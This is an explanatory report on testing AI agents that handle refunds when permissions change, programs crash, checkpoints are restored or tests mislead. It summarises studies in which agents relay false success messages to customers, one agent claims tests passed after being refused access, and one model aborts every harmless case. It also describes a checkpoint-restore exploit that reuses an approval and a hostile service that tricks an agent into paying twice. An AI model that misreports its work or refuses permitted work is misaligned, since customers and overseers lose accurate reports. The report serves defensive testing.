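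One objection is that a person dealing with the agency directly could lose the deposit too. Bhatia and Neuman reply that a person could negotiate, complain or decide to hand over the documents, while the monitor gives the user no choice. They propose that if stopping could cause an irreversible loss, the system should first show the user what it has completed or reversed, what is pending and what cannot be reversed. The user would then choose which loss to accept. They also want each permission to carry instructions for compensation, though no instruction can recover a forfeited deposit.

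The paper makes an argument and contains no experiment. It acknowledges difficulties with asking the user, who may be asleep or may have learned to click through frequent warnings. Users can also waive only those protections that exist for their own benefit. In the rental example, the data belongs to the user, so the user can waive its protection. The refund limit protects the shop, so the agent should ask a manager rather than the customer.

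Suppose an agent has to cancel a customer's replacement item and then refund 120 dollars. If its refund limit falls to 100 dollars between the two steps, the agent is right to withhold the refund, but the customer is left with neither the item nor the money. The agent therefore needs to hand the case to the shop's staff at once and explain that the refund is still outstanding. A test that checks only for unauthorised refunds would pass an agent that stops without telling anyone.

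Agents often find a permitted way forward when one exists. In 42 of the runs with protected services in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the agent could recover after the change, for example by renewing an outdated condition. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30, Gemma in 27 and Sonnet in 16. In a separate coding experiment, the instructions named a second place to publish if the agent lost permission to release to production. After a silent revocation, the three strongest models published there in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining run. Explicit instructions about what to do after a refusal therefore seem worth including in both the workflow and the test.

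### A test matrix for the refund

The matrix below assumes that the rules and permissions in force at the time of the write apply, and that the write happens when the payment service accepts the request. The approval row uses a refund large enough to need a manager's approval.

| Change | Before the agent's check | After the check, before the service accepts the refund | After the service accepts the refund |
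|---|---|---|---|
| Limit falls to 100 dollars | Agent asks a manager | Service refuses; agent asks a manager | Refund stands; agent finishes the task |
| Shop revokes the right to refund | Agent hands over the case | Service refuses; agent hands over the case | Refund stands; agent does only the steps it may still do |
| Approval expires | Agent requests a new one | Service refuses; agent requests a new one | Refund stands; nobody can reuse the approval |
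| Tool switches from dollars to cents | Agent reads the new description and sends 12,000 | Service rejects the old format; agent rereads the description | Refund stands; agent reads later amounts as cents |
| Quota falls to zero for an hour | Agent waits or hands over the case | Service refuses without paying; agent waits or hands over the case | Refund stands; agent finishes the task |

The middle column needs two versions, one where the agent hasn't yet sent the refund and one where the request is already queued. The tester should also run each change with and without a notice, since the models differed so much between the two.

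Testers can check the model and the enforcement layer separately. They can replace the agent with a script that always sends the refund, to see whether the service refuses it. They can also run the real agent in a sandbox with enforcement switched off, to see what the model would have done without it.

As with changed data, the tester should include harmless changes, such as lowering the limit to 150 dollars, which still permits the refund. In a simplified experiment in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, models had to commit or abort without a chance to recheck, and GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all 54 harmless cases.

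## What happens when a workflow stops halfway?

When a rule change stops the refund workflow, the agent can still hand over the case. It can't do this in a crash, because the program running it stops. The model may also lose its context, while every change the workflow has made stays in place. When the program restarts, it first has to find out which steps took effect.

### Three places to crash

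Suppose the runtime (the part of the agent framework that carries out and records calls) writes "refund in progress" to disk before it sends the refund, and "refund completed" once the reply arrives.

| Where the program crashes | Runtime's record | What has happened | What the restart should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the refund | In progress | Nobody has paid | Send the refund |
| After the refund, before the record | In progress | The shop has paid 120 dollars | Record the refund and continue |
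| After the record, before the email | Completed | The shop has paid; the customer has no email | Close the ticket if it is still open, then send the email |

A crash just before the refund is paid leaves the same record as a crash just after, so the record doesn't show whether the refund still needs to be paid. Writing "completed" before sending the refund wouldn't help, because a crash between the two steps would leave a record of a refund that was never paid. The payment and the record are in separate systems, so a crash can always happen after one is updated and before the other is. The restarted workflow therefore has to check with the payment service whether the refund was paid, which is called reconciliation.

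If the workflow crashes after recording the refund, the record shows that the refund was issued, but the restarted workflow also needs to determine which steps remain. It can safely close the ticket again, but sending a second email would do harm, so the email needs its own entries. Even then, if the workflow crashes just after sending the email and before recording that it was sent, the restarted workflow can't tell whether the email went out.

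The record must also survive the crash. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested two kinds of interruption. After a brief interruption, agents recovered if they could resume the call under a stable identifier, and in all 72 matched pairs they failed without it. When the process was lost, they needed state stored outside it. These results are a good reason to test a dropped connection and a killed process separately, although they nearly follow from the design.

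### Xu's crash experiments

Xu compared several versions of one runtime, and the tests covered these crash points. The simulated target could add an alert, create or update a ticket, or change a case's status if its current status was the expected one. Xu injected ten classes of fault, shown here with refund examples.

| Fault class | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated authorisation | The agent's right to refund has lapsed |
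| Crash after reserving the action | The runtime stops after noting that it will pay |
| Crash in flight, before the effect | The runtime stops as it is about to pay |
| Lost or delayed reply | The shop pays, but the runtime hears nothing in time |
| Crash after the effect, before the record | The shop pays and the runtime stops |
| Error while saving evidence | The runtime can't store its proof of the refund |
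| Error while recording completion | The runtime can't mark the refund as completed |
| Pause, resume or hard stop | An operator halts the workflow |
| Replay or duplicate delivery | The refund request arrives again |
| Tampering with evidence | Someone edits the stored proof |

Xu compared four main configurations. The fail-open version acted even without valid authorisation and kept no durable record. The fail-closed version refused to act without it. A third version also saved authorisations and an ordinary log to disk. The full version recorded each action in a ledger before and after sending it, used idempotency keys, reconciled after a crash and sealed its evidence against tampering. Three ablations each removed one part of the full version: the ledger, reconciliation or sealing.

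The counts below are per platform, and were the same on Windows and Linux.

| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effect | 0 of 100 | Fail-open: 100 of 100 |
| Repeated effect after a crash or replay | 0 of 200 | Each simpler version: 117 of 200 |
| Repeated effect after a lost or delayed reply | 0 of 100 | Each simpler version: 66 of 100 |
| Effect without a final record | 0 of 170 | No action ledger: 170 of 170 |
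| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | No action ledger: 200 of 300 |
| Ambiguous outcome after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | No reconciliation: 100 of 100 |

The version without reconciliation shows what Xu means by saying that idempotency is not recovery. It caused no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome of any of the 100 crashes that happened after an effect. In the refund workflow, the customer would have the right amount of money, but the ticket would still be open and the email would not have been sent.

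That result depends partly on how the runtime treats unfinished actions. Xu's runtime reports them as ambiguous and doesn't resend them. If a service returns the original result whenever it receives the same key, resending the request with that key also shows what happened. Reconciliation matters most when the service doesn't return the original result or the key has expired.

The simpler versions repeated fewer effects than one might expect because they never repeated the status change after a lost reply. The target rejected that change once the case had left its earlier status.

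The simplest fail-closed version blocked every unauthorised action and ran as fast as the fail-open one. The full version ran at about one-seventh of that speed, completing 42 operations per second instead of 319 on Linux and 3 instead of 21 on Windows. Xu didn't measure how much each safeguard contributed to the slowdown. The delay would rarely matter for a support agent that spends seconds composing each call, but it could for a service handling many agents at once.

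The full version also did not mark an action as completed until it had saved the evidence. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, even though the runtime sends each write before it tries to save the evidence. The shop therefore has to choose between leaving tickets open for refunds it has already paid and closing them without proof. Sealing detected all 89 confirmed cases of tampering, and removing it made no difference to duplicates or missing records in the comparisons Xu ran. A team that doesn't need protection against tampering can probably do without sealing.

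The study is an unreviewed preprint by one author, who built both the runtime and its target and hasn't published the code or data. The 7,513 trials on each platform reuse 24 constructed cases. When Xu grouped the lost-reply trials by case, the full version had fewer duplicates than the fail-open version in 8 of 12 cases and tied in 4. The matching results on Windows and Linux come from the same inputs, so they aren't an independent replication. The counts are good evidence that the mechanisms work as designed, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real shop's refunds would go wrong.

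### What a restart should do

For each write without a final entry, the runtime asks the target system whether the write took effect. For the refund, there are three possible answers:

- **The refund exists.** The runtime records it as completed and goes on to the ticket.
- **The refund doesn't exist and can no longer arrive.** The runtime sends it with the original idempotency key.
- **The answer is unknown.** The runtime keeps the case open and asks a colleague.

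After a restart, as after a timeout, an empty refund list doesn't prove that no refund was made. The runtime should also recheck the order and the refund rule before paying, since either may have changed if the program was down for hours. Only one copy of the runtime should resume the case, because two copies may both find no refund and both pay.

In a separate set of planned restarts, Xu's full version completed all 138 applicable recoveries. The median recovery time was 0.28 seconds on Linux and 1.09 seconds on Windows. Real reconciliation could take much longer if the payment provider settles requests slowly.

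### Why a checkpoint can pay twice

Many frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can return to after an error. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's state but can't reverse a payment. If an agent issues a refund and then returns to a checkpoint saved before the refund, the restored state has no record of it.

An ordinary program might then send exactly the same request, which the payment service could recognise as a repeat, but a language model writes the request again and may change it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends 500 dollars to Bob with a randomly generated reference. Bob also controls a service that confirms receipts, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again with a new reference. The bank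 processes these as two different transfers, so Bob receives 1,000 dollars.

In the experiment, all 10 runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate, while none of the 10 runs without a restored checkpoint did. The test used one model, and the simulated bank recognised duplicates only by their reference, so it could not detect a duplicate with a new reference. This is another reason not to let the model generate the key. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in 12 agent frameworks. Many came from users' bug reports, which show that the problem occurs but not how often.

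*Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports more mixed results from live tests. An agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK didn't repeat a charge when a new process restored its session. In LangGraph, a framework that can pause for approval, an accidental extra resume was also harmless. But when a second resume carried an edited decision, LangGraph ignored the edit and ran the tool again with the old value. If a manager changed a refund from $120 to $100 this way, the customer could receive $120 twice.

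Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who obtains approval to delete one customer's data, returns the agent to the moment after the approval, and reuses the approval to delete another customer's data. Both attempts at this worked when the server checked only whether the approval was genuine. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected them.

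They propose logging every irreversible call outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would return the old result if the intention was the same and block the call if it had changed, unless someone deliberately started a new branch. They haven't built this system, and the second model could misjudge a call. For the refund, it is simpler to store the original request and its key outside the checkpoint and resend them unchanged.

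### Partial batches

A program can leave a job half done without crashing. Suppose the agent sends ten refunds in one batch and an error stops it after six. Repeating the whole batch without idempotency keys pays six customers twice, while abandoning it leaves four without their money. The runtime needs a separate record and key for each refund so that it can send only the missing four.

Some agents write a block of code that makes several calls, and an ordinary error in that code can also stop the workflow halfway. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied such failures without injecting faults, using 13,988 recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail and payment applications. They found 1,897 failed blocks with at least one write before the error. In 70.6% of them, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same writes again.

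Many repeated actions do no harm, so the researchers replayed a sample of 200 cases and compared the databases before and after recovery. Of 143 confirmed partial executions with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful action. After adjusting for the sampling, the estimated share that led to harm is 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

| Harm during recovery | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an effect | 20 |
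| The agent made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product | 6 |
| The agent deleted something unrelated, such as the user's existing shopping cart | 4 |

The harm remained at the end of every one of these runs. Partial execution may not have caused all of it, since an agent can order the wrong product without an earlier error. Almost all the confirmed cases came from the shopping application, and few of the sampled runs used models from 2026. The estimate is therefore more useful as evidence that natural failures can cause these harms than as a measure of how often they occur with current agents.

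A monitor that checked only for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but 41% of all the harm. The test for an interrupted refund should therefore also check other orders and records, and count effects other than payments.

Trofimov and Novikov also tried to prevent repeats by making the model give every write an identifier. In 17 selected cases with one small model, this didn't noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote the code. They then calculated how keys derived from the content of each call would have performed. Of the 30 recoveries that did harm, such keys would have caught all the harmful writes in between 14 and 18. However, the keys would also have flagged writes the task required in 30 cases, such as putting a product back into a cart after clearing it. For refunds, the key based on the returned item avoids both problems.

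### Sagas and compensation

If a workflow can't continue, the remaining option is to undo its completed steps. Databases can often discard all the changes of an unfinished transaction, but a refund workflow spans a payment company, a ticket system and a mail service, which no single database controls.

The usual substitute is a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and gives each step a compensation *C*. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the software runs

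*C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The software undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If a hotel booking depends on a flight, for example, the software cancels the hotel first.

Compensation works fairly well for a charge. Refunding a 120-dollar charge returns the customer's balance to where it started, though the customer may lose interest earnings or pay a fee in between. An email can't be undone this way, because a second email can correct the first but can't reverse a purchase the customer has already made in response to it.

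A tool also has to declare which action reverses its effects. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare whether it is read-only or destructive. The protocol has no direct way to declare the reverse action, who may perform it, what it costs or how long it remains possible. Missing permissions can also prevent a reversal, because an agent that has lost the right to issue refunds may also have lost the right to correct one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule allowing an action should also allow the compensating action if the conditions for the original action stop holding.

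Compensation isn't always the right response to a failure. If the refund goes through and the ticket system then breaks down, the customer is still entitled to the money. Taking back the 120 dollars would make things worse, so the runtime should keep trying to close the ticket. It should reverse the refund only if the refund itself was wrong.

### Putting irreversible steps last

A workflow does lasting damage if it completes an irreversible step and then has to abandon the job. Suppose it has *n* steps, step *i* succeeds with probability *s*ᵢ, and the steps are independent. If the irreversible step comes in position *k*, the chance that it succeeds and a later step fails is

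*P*(*k*) = *s*₁*s*₂…*s*ₖ − *s*₁*s*₂…*s*ₙ.

The second product covers all the steps, so their order doesn't affect it. Moving the irreversible step later adds factors of at most 1 to the first product, so the risk falls or stays the same. If the irreversible step comes last, the two products are equal and the risk is zero.

For example, suppose a workflow has three writes, one of them an email, and each fails permanently 5% of the time. If the email goes first, the workflow sends it but fails to finish 9.3% of the time. This drops to 4.5% if the email goes second and to zero if it goes last. The software should also run any check that could stop the workflow, such as validating the email address, before sending the email.

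The rule doesn't help when it is unknown whether an email was sent. It also can't fully protect a workflow with two irreversible steps, because the first may already have taken effect when the second fails. If either step would do equal harm without the other, the less reliable one should go first, because its failure then stops the workflow before the other takes effect.

The order of steps should also depend on more than reversibility. The rule would put closing the ticket before paying the refund, because closing is easier to undo. If the program crashed between the two steps, the customer would have no refund and the ticket would no longer be on the list of open cases. It is better to mark the ticket "refund in progress", pay the refund, close the ticket and then send the email. If the program crashes before the payment, a colleague can still see the unfinished case.

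### SagaLLM, Robust Agent Compensation and Atomix

Three systems apply these ideas to agents. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a planner that pairs each step with a compensation. It records the data, the completed operations and the dependencies between them, so it can determine what to reverse after a failure. Separate validation agents check the plan.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves planning to an ordinary agent and logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries temporary errors and then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it reverses everything in the log, starting with the latest dependent action. Developers can specify the compensating actions, or a language model can guess them.

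*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides writes by how easily software can undo them. It carries out reversible writes immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. It holds back irreversible writes until the job is ready to commit and no earlier work on the same record can still arrive.

| | SagaLLM | RAC | Atomix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the compensation? | A language model | A developer, the tool's definition or a language model | The developer of the tool's adapter |
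| When does an email go out? | When its step runs | When the agent calls the tool | When the whole job commits |
| What happens after a failure? | It compensates and may plan again | It retries, tries alternatives, then reverses everything | It compensates for reversible writes and discards those it has held back |

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, running each task three times. On five planning tasks whose descriptions mentioned the possible failures, RAC succeeded in all 15 runs and SagaLLM in 14. RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens per task, while SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000. On three tasks with unexpected failures, RAC succeeded in 8 of 9 runs and SagaLLM in 4. On customer-service tasks, their success rates differed by no more than two percentage points.

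In one of the harder tasks, which resembles a partial batch, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the other two. RAC succeeded twice and SagaLLM once. RAC recorded 15 compensating actions, although only two bookings needed cancelling. When Perera and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, both systems failed in all three runs.

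These results only weakly favour RAC. Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's published code to run it, so they may have measured a weaker version. Three runs per task are also too few to establish a success rate, and the paper gives RAC's result on one planning task as three out of three in one place and one out of three in another. The difference in cost is easier to believe, because SagaLLM plans for many possible failures and RAC responds only to those that occur.

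RAC has two weaknesses that matter for the refund. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it could do nothing about an email that was already sent. Its published algorithm also retries calls after temporary errors without first checking whether they took effect. If the payment service's reply was lost, a retry could pay the refund twice unless the service detected the duplicate request.

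Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on shop tasks from τ-bench, using GPT-4.1 and a 30% chance of a fault on each call. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without duplicates or leftover changes. Most of the other recovery methods, including a basic saga, completed between 0% and 7%. Returning to a checkpoint completed 16 of 30 (53%), which is not clearly different from Atomix's result.

The separate email test did distinguish them. Each method faced 500 jobs that should have ended without an email.

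| Method | Emails sent wrongly |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Return to a checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Basic saga | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified as reversible | 300 of 500 |

All the methods also delivered the 500 emails they should have sent. Atomix's result is convincing because it follows from the mechanism, in which an unsent email needs no compensation. Two older methods with code written specifically for the email tool also sent no emails wrongly. The protection depends on the developer's classification, as the last row shows.

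If a system holds back a write, the agent can't use its result in later steps. Atomix reports the email to the agent as queued, so an agent that says it was sent would be overclaiming. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and holds back all outward-facing actions until software has checked the whole task. It intercepted all 45 risky workflows in the paper's tests before any harmful effect, compared with 14 for defences adapted from existing systems. But if the shop also held back the refund, the agent couldn't quote the payment's reference number in the email.

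The published percentages come from different tasks, models and faults, so they don't show which system is best. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over time, found no shared benchmark for comparing recovery methods. In the shop's refund, the email and the payment are the two steps hardest to put right. The shop can hold back the email and reconcile the payment without needing a language model to choose a compensating action.

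### When the clean-up fails

A compensation is also a write, so it can time out, arrive twice or act on old information. If the shop refunds the wrong customer and has to charge the 120 dollars back, that charge needs its own key, record and read-back, just as the refund did.

The software also has to continue sensibly when a compensation fails. RAC's published algorithm stops the rollback at the first failed compensation and reports an error to the log and the user. Actions further down the list stay in place, even if the software could have reversed them. Atomix labels failed compensations as unresolved. It also records a partial commit when it has released one held-back write and can't complete another. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, no software above the tools can rule out partial commits unless the tools support a joint commit.

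Knight Capital, an American trading firm, showed in 2012 how a rollback can add to the damage. No AI agent was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes what happened:

1. Knight installed new order-routing code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function. The eighth server still responded to the setting by running that function.
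3. On 1 August, the old function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that customers' orders had been filled.
4. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old function then started on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million. The rollback returned seven servers to an earlier version, but that version was unsafe with the new setting. For reconciliation, Knight would first have had to find out which code each server was running and how that code handled incoming orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

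### Reporting what remains undone

An agent that stops halfway should report each write separately, because "the refund workflow failed" doesn't tell a colleague whether the customer has the money. A useful report on the refund might look like this:

| Step | Status | What the colleague should do |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 120 dollars | Paid, confirmed by the payment service | Don't pay again |
| Ticket | Open | Close it after resolving the email |
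| Email to the customer | Unknown; the program crashed while sending it | Check the mail service before sending another |

The software should build this report from its records and the results of reconciliation, because a restarted model may not have the earlier steps in its context. The report should also list failed compensations and irreversible effects. The tester then compares each line with the effect ledger. An "unknown" entry is correct only if the runtime queried the target and the outcome still could not be determined.

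To test the whole workflow, the tester stops the program before and after each write and after each record, then restarts it. In other runs, the tester should return the agent to a checkpoint from before the refund, interrupt a batch of ten refunds after the sixth, and make a charge-back time out. The tester should also stop the program a second time during its recovery, because the cause of the first crash may still be there.

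## How can a test result mislead?

A refund agent can avoid duplicate payments in every timeout and crash test and still pay a customer twice in its first week of real work. A mistake in the test harness can also make a good agent fail. Most of the known causes of misleading results are easy to check for once the tester knows about them.

### The fault may never have fired

If the fault never fires, the run is an ordinary one, and counting it as a fault test usually makes the agent look better than it is. When Iannillo and colleagues checked their logs, 55 of the 450 runs that should have contained a fault (12.2%) had none. In 29 of these the agent never called a tool, and in the other 26 the proxy had selected an intermittent fault that never became active. Faults lowered the average task score by 60% with these runs included and by 67% without them.

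Both figures are worth reporting. The 60% is the result for agents assigned this mix of faults, while the 67% is closer to the effect of a fault that fires. But the runs where no fault fired weren't a random sample. Agents scored lower on the tasks in those runs when the proxy was idle (7.61 out of ten, against 8.15 for the rest), so leaving those runs out also changes the mix of tasks.

The faults that fire may also differ from the planned mix. Permanent wrong answers made up 12.5% of the plan in this experiment but 28.9% of the faults that fired. The proxy usually selected one fault per run, and a permanent fault then hit every later call. Runs with wrong answers averaged 7.5 faults, compared with 4.2 for runs with error messages, probably because the agent is more likely to continue after a reply that looks successful. Intermittent faults fired less often than intended. Under the design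 formula, an intermittent delay should have hit about 25% of calls while it was selected, but in the released software it hits about 10%.

Receipts solve most of this. Where they are missing, the tester can calculate the worst case. Xu couldn't verify 500 trials per platform, which left 100 of the 300 pairs in one comparison unknown. In the known pairs, the full runtime repeated no effects and the simplest one repeated 117. If the full runtime had repeated an effect in all 100 unknown pairs and the simplest in none, the totals would be 100 and 117 out of 300, so the full runtime would still have repeated fewer. However, its rate of repeated effects could be anywhere from 0% to 33%.

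### The result may not support the claim

Suppose the payment service reports that a refund succeeded but pays nothing, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The agent may never have opened the refund list, which would have shown that the refund was unpaid. A tester who concludes that the agent ignored contrary evidence would then be wrong, and might choose the wrong fix. An agent that doesn't check the list needs a read-back built into its workflow, but adding one won't help an agent that checks and disregards what it finds.

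*SSCBench* measures how often these two cases get mixed up. It injects four kinds of false information into the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench:

- a return flight dated too early
- the wrong type of payment method
- the wrong option for an ordered item
- a success message for a flight change that never took place

The benchmark has 30 cases of each kind. For every case, the researchers first showed that an agent could find contrary evidence with its normal tools before it had to use the false information. They tested five agents, built on two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An agent faced a fault only in tasks it had already solved without one. The fault fired in 1,189 of the 1,191 fault-injection runs.

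A run "adopts" the fault if the agent treats the false information as true in a message or an action. To claim that the agent did so despite contrary evidence, the tester has to show that

*T*_E < *T*_S,

where *T*_E is the moment the contrary evidence enters the agent's context and *T*_S is the moment the agent first uses the affected fact. The evidence also has to come from an authoritative source, concern the same record and request, be unaffected by the injected fault, and be enough to contradict the false information. For the refund, the payment service's list would qualify if the agent read it after the refund call and it covered this order. A general page about refund times would not.

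The false success message is the closest case to the refund. The main analysis used one run per agent and case, 141 in all.

| When the agent saw that the booking was unchanged | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before it first relied on the change | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

The agents adopted the fault in 72% of runs. This figure reliably measures how far the false message spread, but it would be wrong to report that the agents ignored contrary evidence 72% of the time. In the 101 runs where they adopted the fault, they eventually saw the evidence in 44, and saw it in time in only 17. The share that supports the claim about ignoring evidence is 17 of 57, or 30%.

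GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro both adopted the fault in every run, so ranking them by adoption would produce a tie. But Terra usually checked the booking after telling the customer it had changed, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked. The table doesn't prove that checking earlier would have prevented the errors, because the agents chose whether to check.

The stronger claim holds for the wrong return date. The reply that contained the false date also contained the evidence against it, an outbound flight that left after the supposed return, yet agents adopted the date in all 149 runs. The evidence against the wrong payment type also arrived in the same reply as the error, and agents adopted the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

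The final message can mislead as well. Of the 17 agents that saw the unchanged booking first and adopted the fault anyway, 14 still maintained it at the end. Of the 27 that saw the booking later, 26 had dropped the claim. A test that checks only the last message would count those 26 as recoveries, although each had already given the customer false information. *SSCBench* therefore recommends reporting separate results for preventing the error, later correcting the claim, and repairing any outside effect, with the repair supported by its own evidence.

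Automatic judges made these distinctions poorly. On the full set of 120 runs, the best judges reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.82 for detecting adoption. They found the exact step of the first error in only about half of the runs where the agent adopted the fault. One of them caught 93% of adoptions when the evidence had come first, but only 9% when the agent never saw any evidence. Another flagged 16 of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent met a fault but did not adopt it. A tester should therefore check a judge against human labels separately for each of these groups, including the runs where the agent handled the fault well.

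### The delivery of the error may change the behaviour

A test measures how an agent responds to an error as one framework presents it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) varied that presentation for 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the first study, a read-only tool failed in 60 invented situations, such as looking up a parcel. The error was temporary, fixable by changing the call, or impossible for the agent to fix. The model received the error message either in the tool's reply, as usual, or in a note added to the user's message, with the failed call removed from the history. Each version came with or without one sentence of advice, such as "This cannot be fixed by retrying or by changing the arguments."

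The table shows how often three of the models then did the right thing, in 60 conversations per cell.

| Model and correct response | Error in the tool's reply | Tool's reply with advice | Note | Note with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B repeats the call after a temporary error | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B stops after an unfixable error | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B stops after an unfixable error | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
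| Llama-3.1-8B stops after an unfixable error | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

With the note, Qwen3-8B always retried after a temporary error, and without advice it often made another call when it should have stopped. A tester who saw only the first column would wrongly conclude that it never retries.

The second study added a version that kept the failed call in the history and put the same note and advice in a new user message after it. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an unfixable error in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool reply, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note followed it. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, even adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again" had no effect, but the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed call.

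An average gain can come from only a few models. Keeping the failed call and adding a new message outperformed replacing the call by an average of 3.9 percentage points across the smaller models and 5.3 across the larger ones. The difference disappeared without the two Llama models that drove it.

The effect on whole tasks was less consistent. Software that automatically added the notes raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark. In a small test, a coding agent had to report that a data service had refused it access. It did so in all 12 runs with the notes. Without them, a keyword search found a report in only 7 of 12 runs, and the researchers found that one of those seven messages claimed the tests had passed.

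These studies used open-weight models at their most predictable setting, and the tools in the first two only read data, so the results don't show how large the effect would be for a current commercial model making a refund. They do give a clear reason to test the agent through the framework it will use in production and to save the exact text the model receives. For temporary errors, the model received advice that a retry "is expected to succeed", and the software's general rules treat many timeouts as temporary. A team that switched on this advice after testing its refund agent could cause double payments it had never checked for. Woo and colleagues say that retry advice should be restricted to calls that are safe to repeat.

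Details that seem unrelated to the fault can also decide a result. In the coding test, the folders for the researchers' own software originally had Korean characters in their names, which the models had to copy into file paths. With no fault injected, the version with the notes had a pass rate 67 points lower than the version without them. After the researchers renamed the folders, no clear difference remained. Only the fault-free runs could rule out the notes' handling of errors as the cause.

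### Repeated runs aren't independent

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs with a lost reply and never pays twice. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

When no runs fail, a common shortcut for estimating the upper limit on the failure rate is to divide 3 by the number of runs. Zero failures in 300 independent runs therefore means a failure rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

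But the 300 runs probably come from a small number of task templates with different names and amounts filled in. If an agent handles one run of a template correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too, so the second run adds less information. Li, whose study had twelve templates, corrects for this with an effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the average number of runs per template, and ρ is the intra-class correlation. It is 0 if runs of the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always end the same way. With 300 runs from 12 templates, *m* is 25. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 runs carry as much information as

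300 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 300 / 5.8 ≈ 52

independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 6%.

Running the same templates more times hardly helps. However large *n* becomes, the effective sample can't exceed 60, the number of templates divided by ρ, so the bound can't fall below about 5%. The team needs more templates. With 108 templates and five runs of each, the 540 runs would be equivalent to 300 independent ones and bring the bound back to 1%.

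The weak point in this calculation is ρ. Runs that all succeeded show no variation, so a team can't estimate ρ from them and has to use related experiments or try several values. Li estimated ρ once for each experiment. In Li's episodes with lost replies and other faults that a read-back could resolve, GPT-6 Astra produced no duplicates, but the 95% interval for its duplicate rate still reached 9%, about what Li's method would give for 40 independent runs.

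Treating repeated trials of the same case as independent can make weak evidence look overwhelming. When Xu compared the full and simplest runtimes after lost or delayed replies, the adjusted p-value was about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ if every trial counted separately. But the trials reused only 12 cases. In an illustrative calculation with one result per case, the p-value was 0.008, or about 0.10 after a strict correction for 13 comparisons. The full runtime is probably better, since no case favoured the simplest one, but this experiment alone doesn't make that nearly certain.

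Rerunning an identical test on a fully deterministic system will give the same result, so it adds no new evidence. Such reruns check the software, but the tester should not count them in the sample size.

Even a correct bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. If all 108 templates describe customers returning one item, the 1% bound doesn't cover a customer who returns three items.

### A simulated service may be simpler than the real one

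Li's 31 automatic tests are good evidence that the simulated services behave as designed, but they can't show that real providers behave the same way. Xu's target honoured every idempotency key, and Xu notes that the protection depends on this.

A test can also be harsher than reality. For example, almost all the faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected were permanent. In other ways their test was milder than reality, because the proxy couldn't produce shortened replies or renamed fields, which real services can send.

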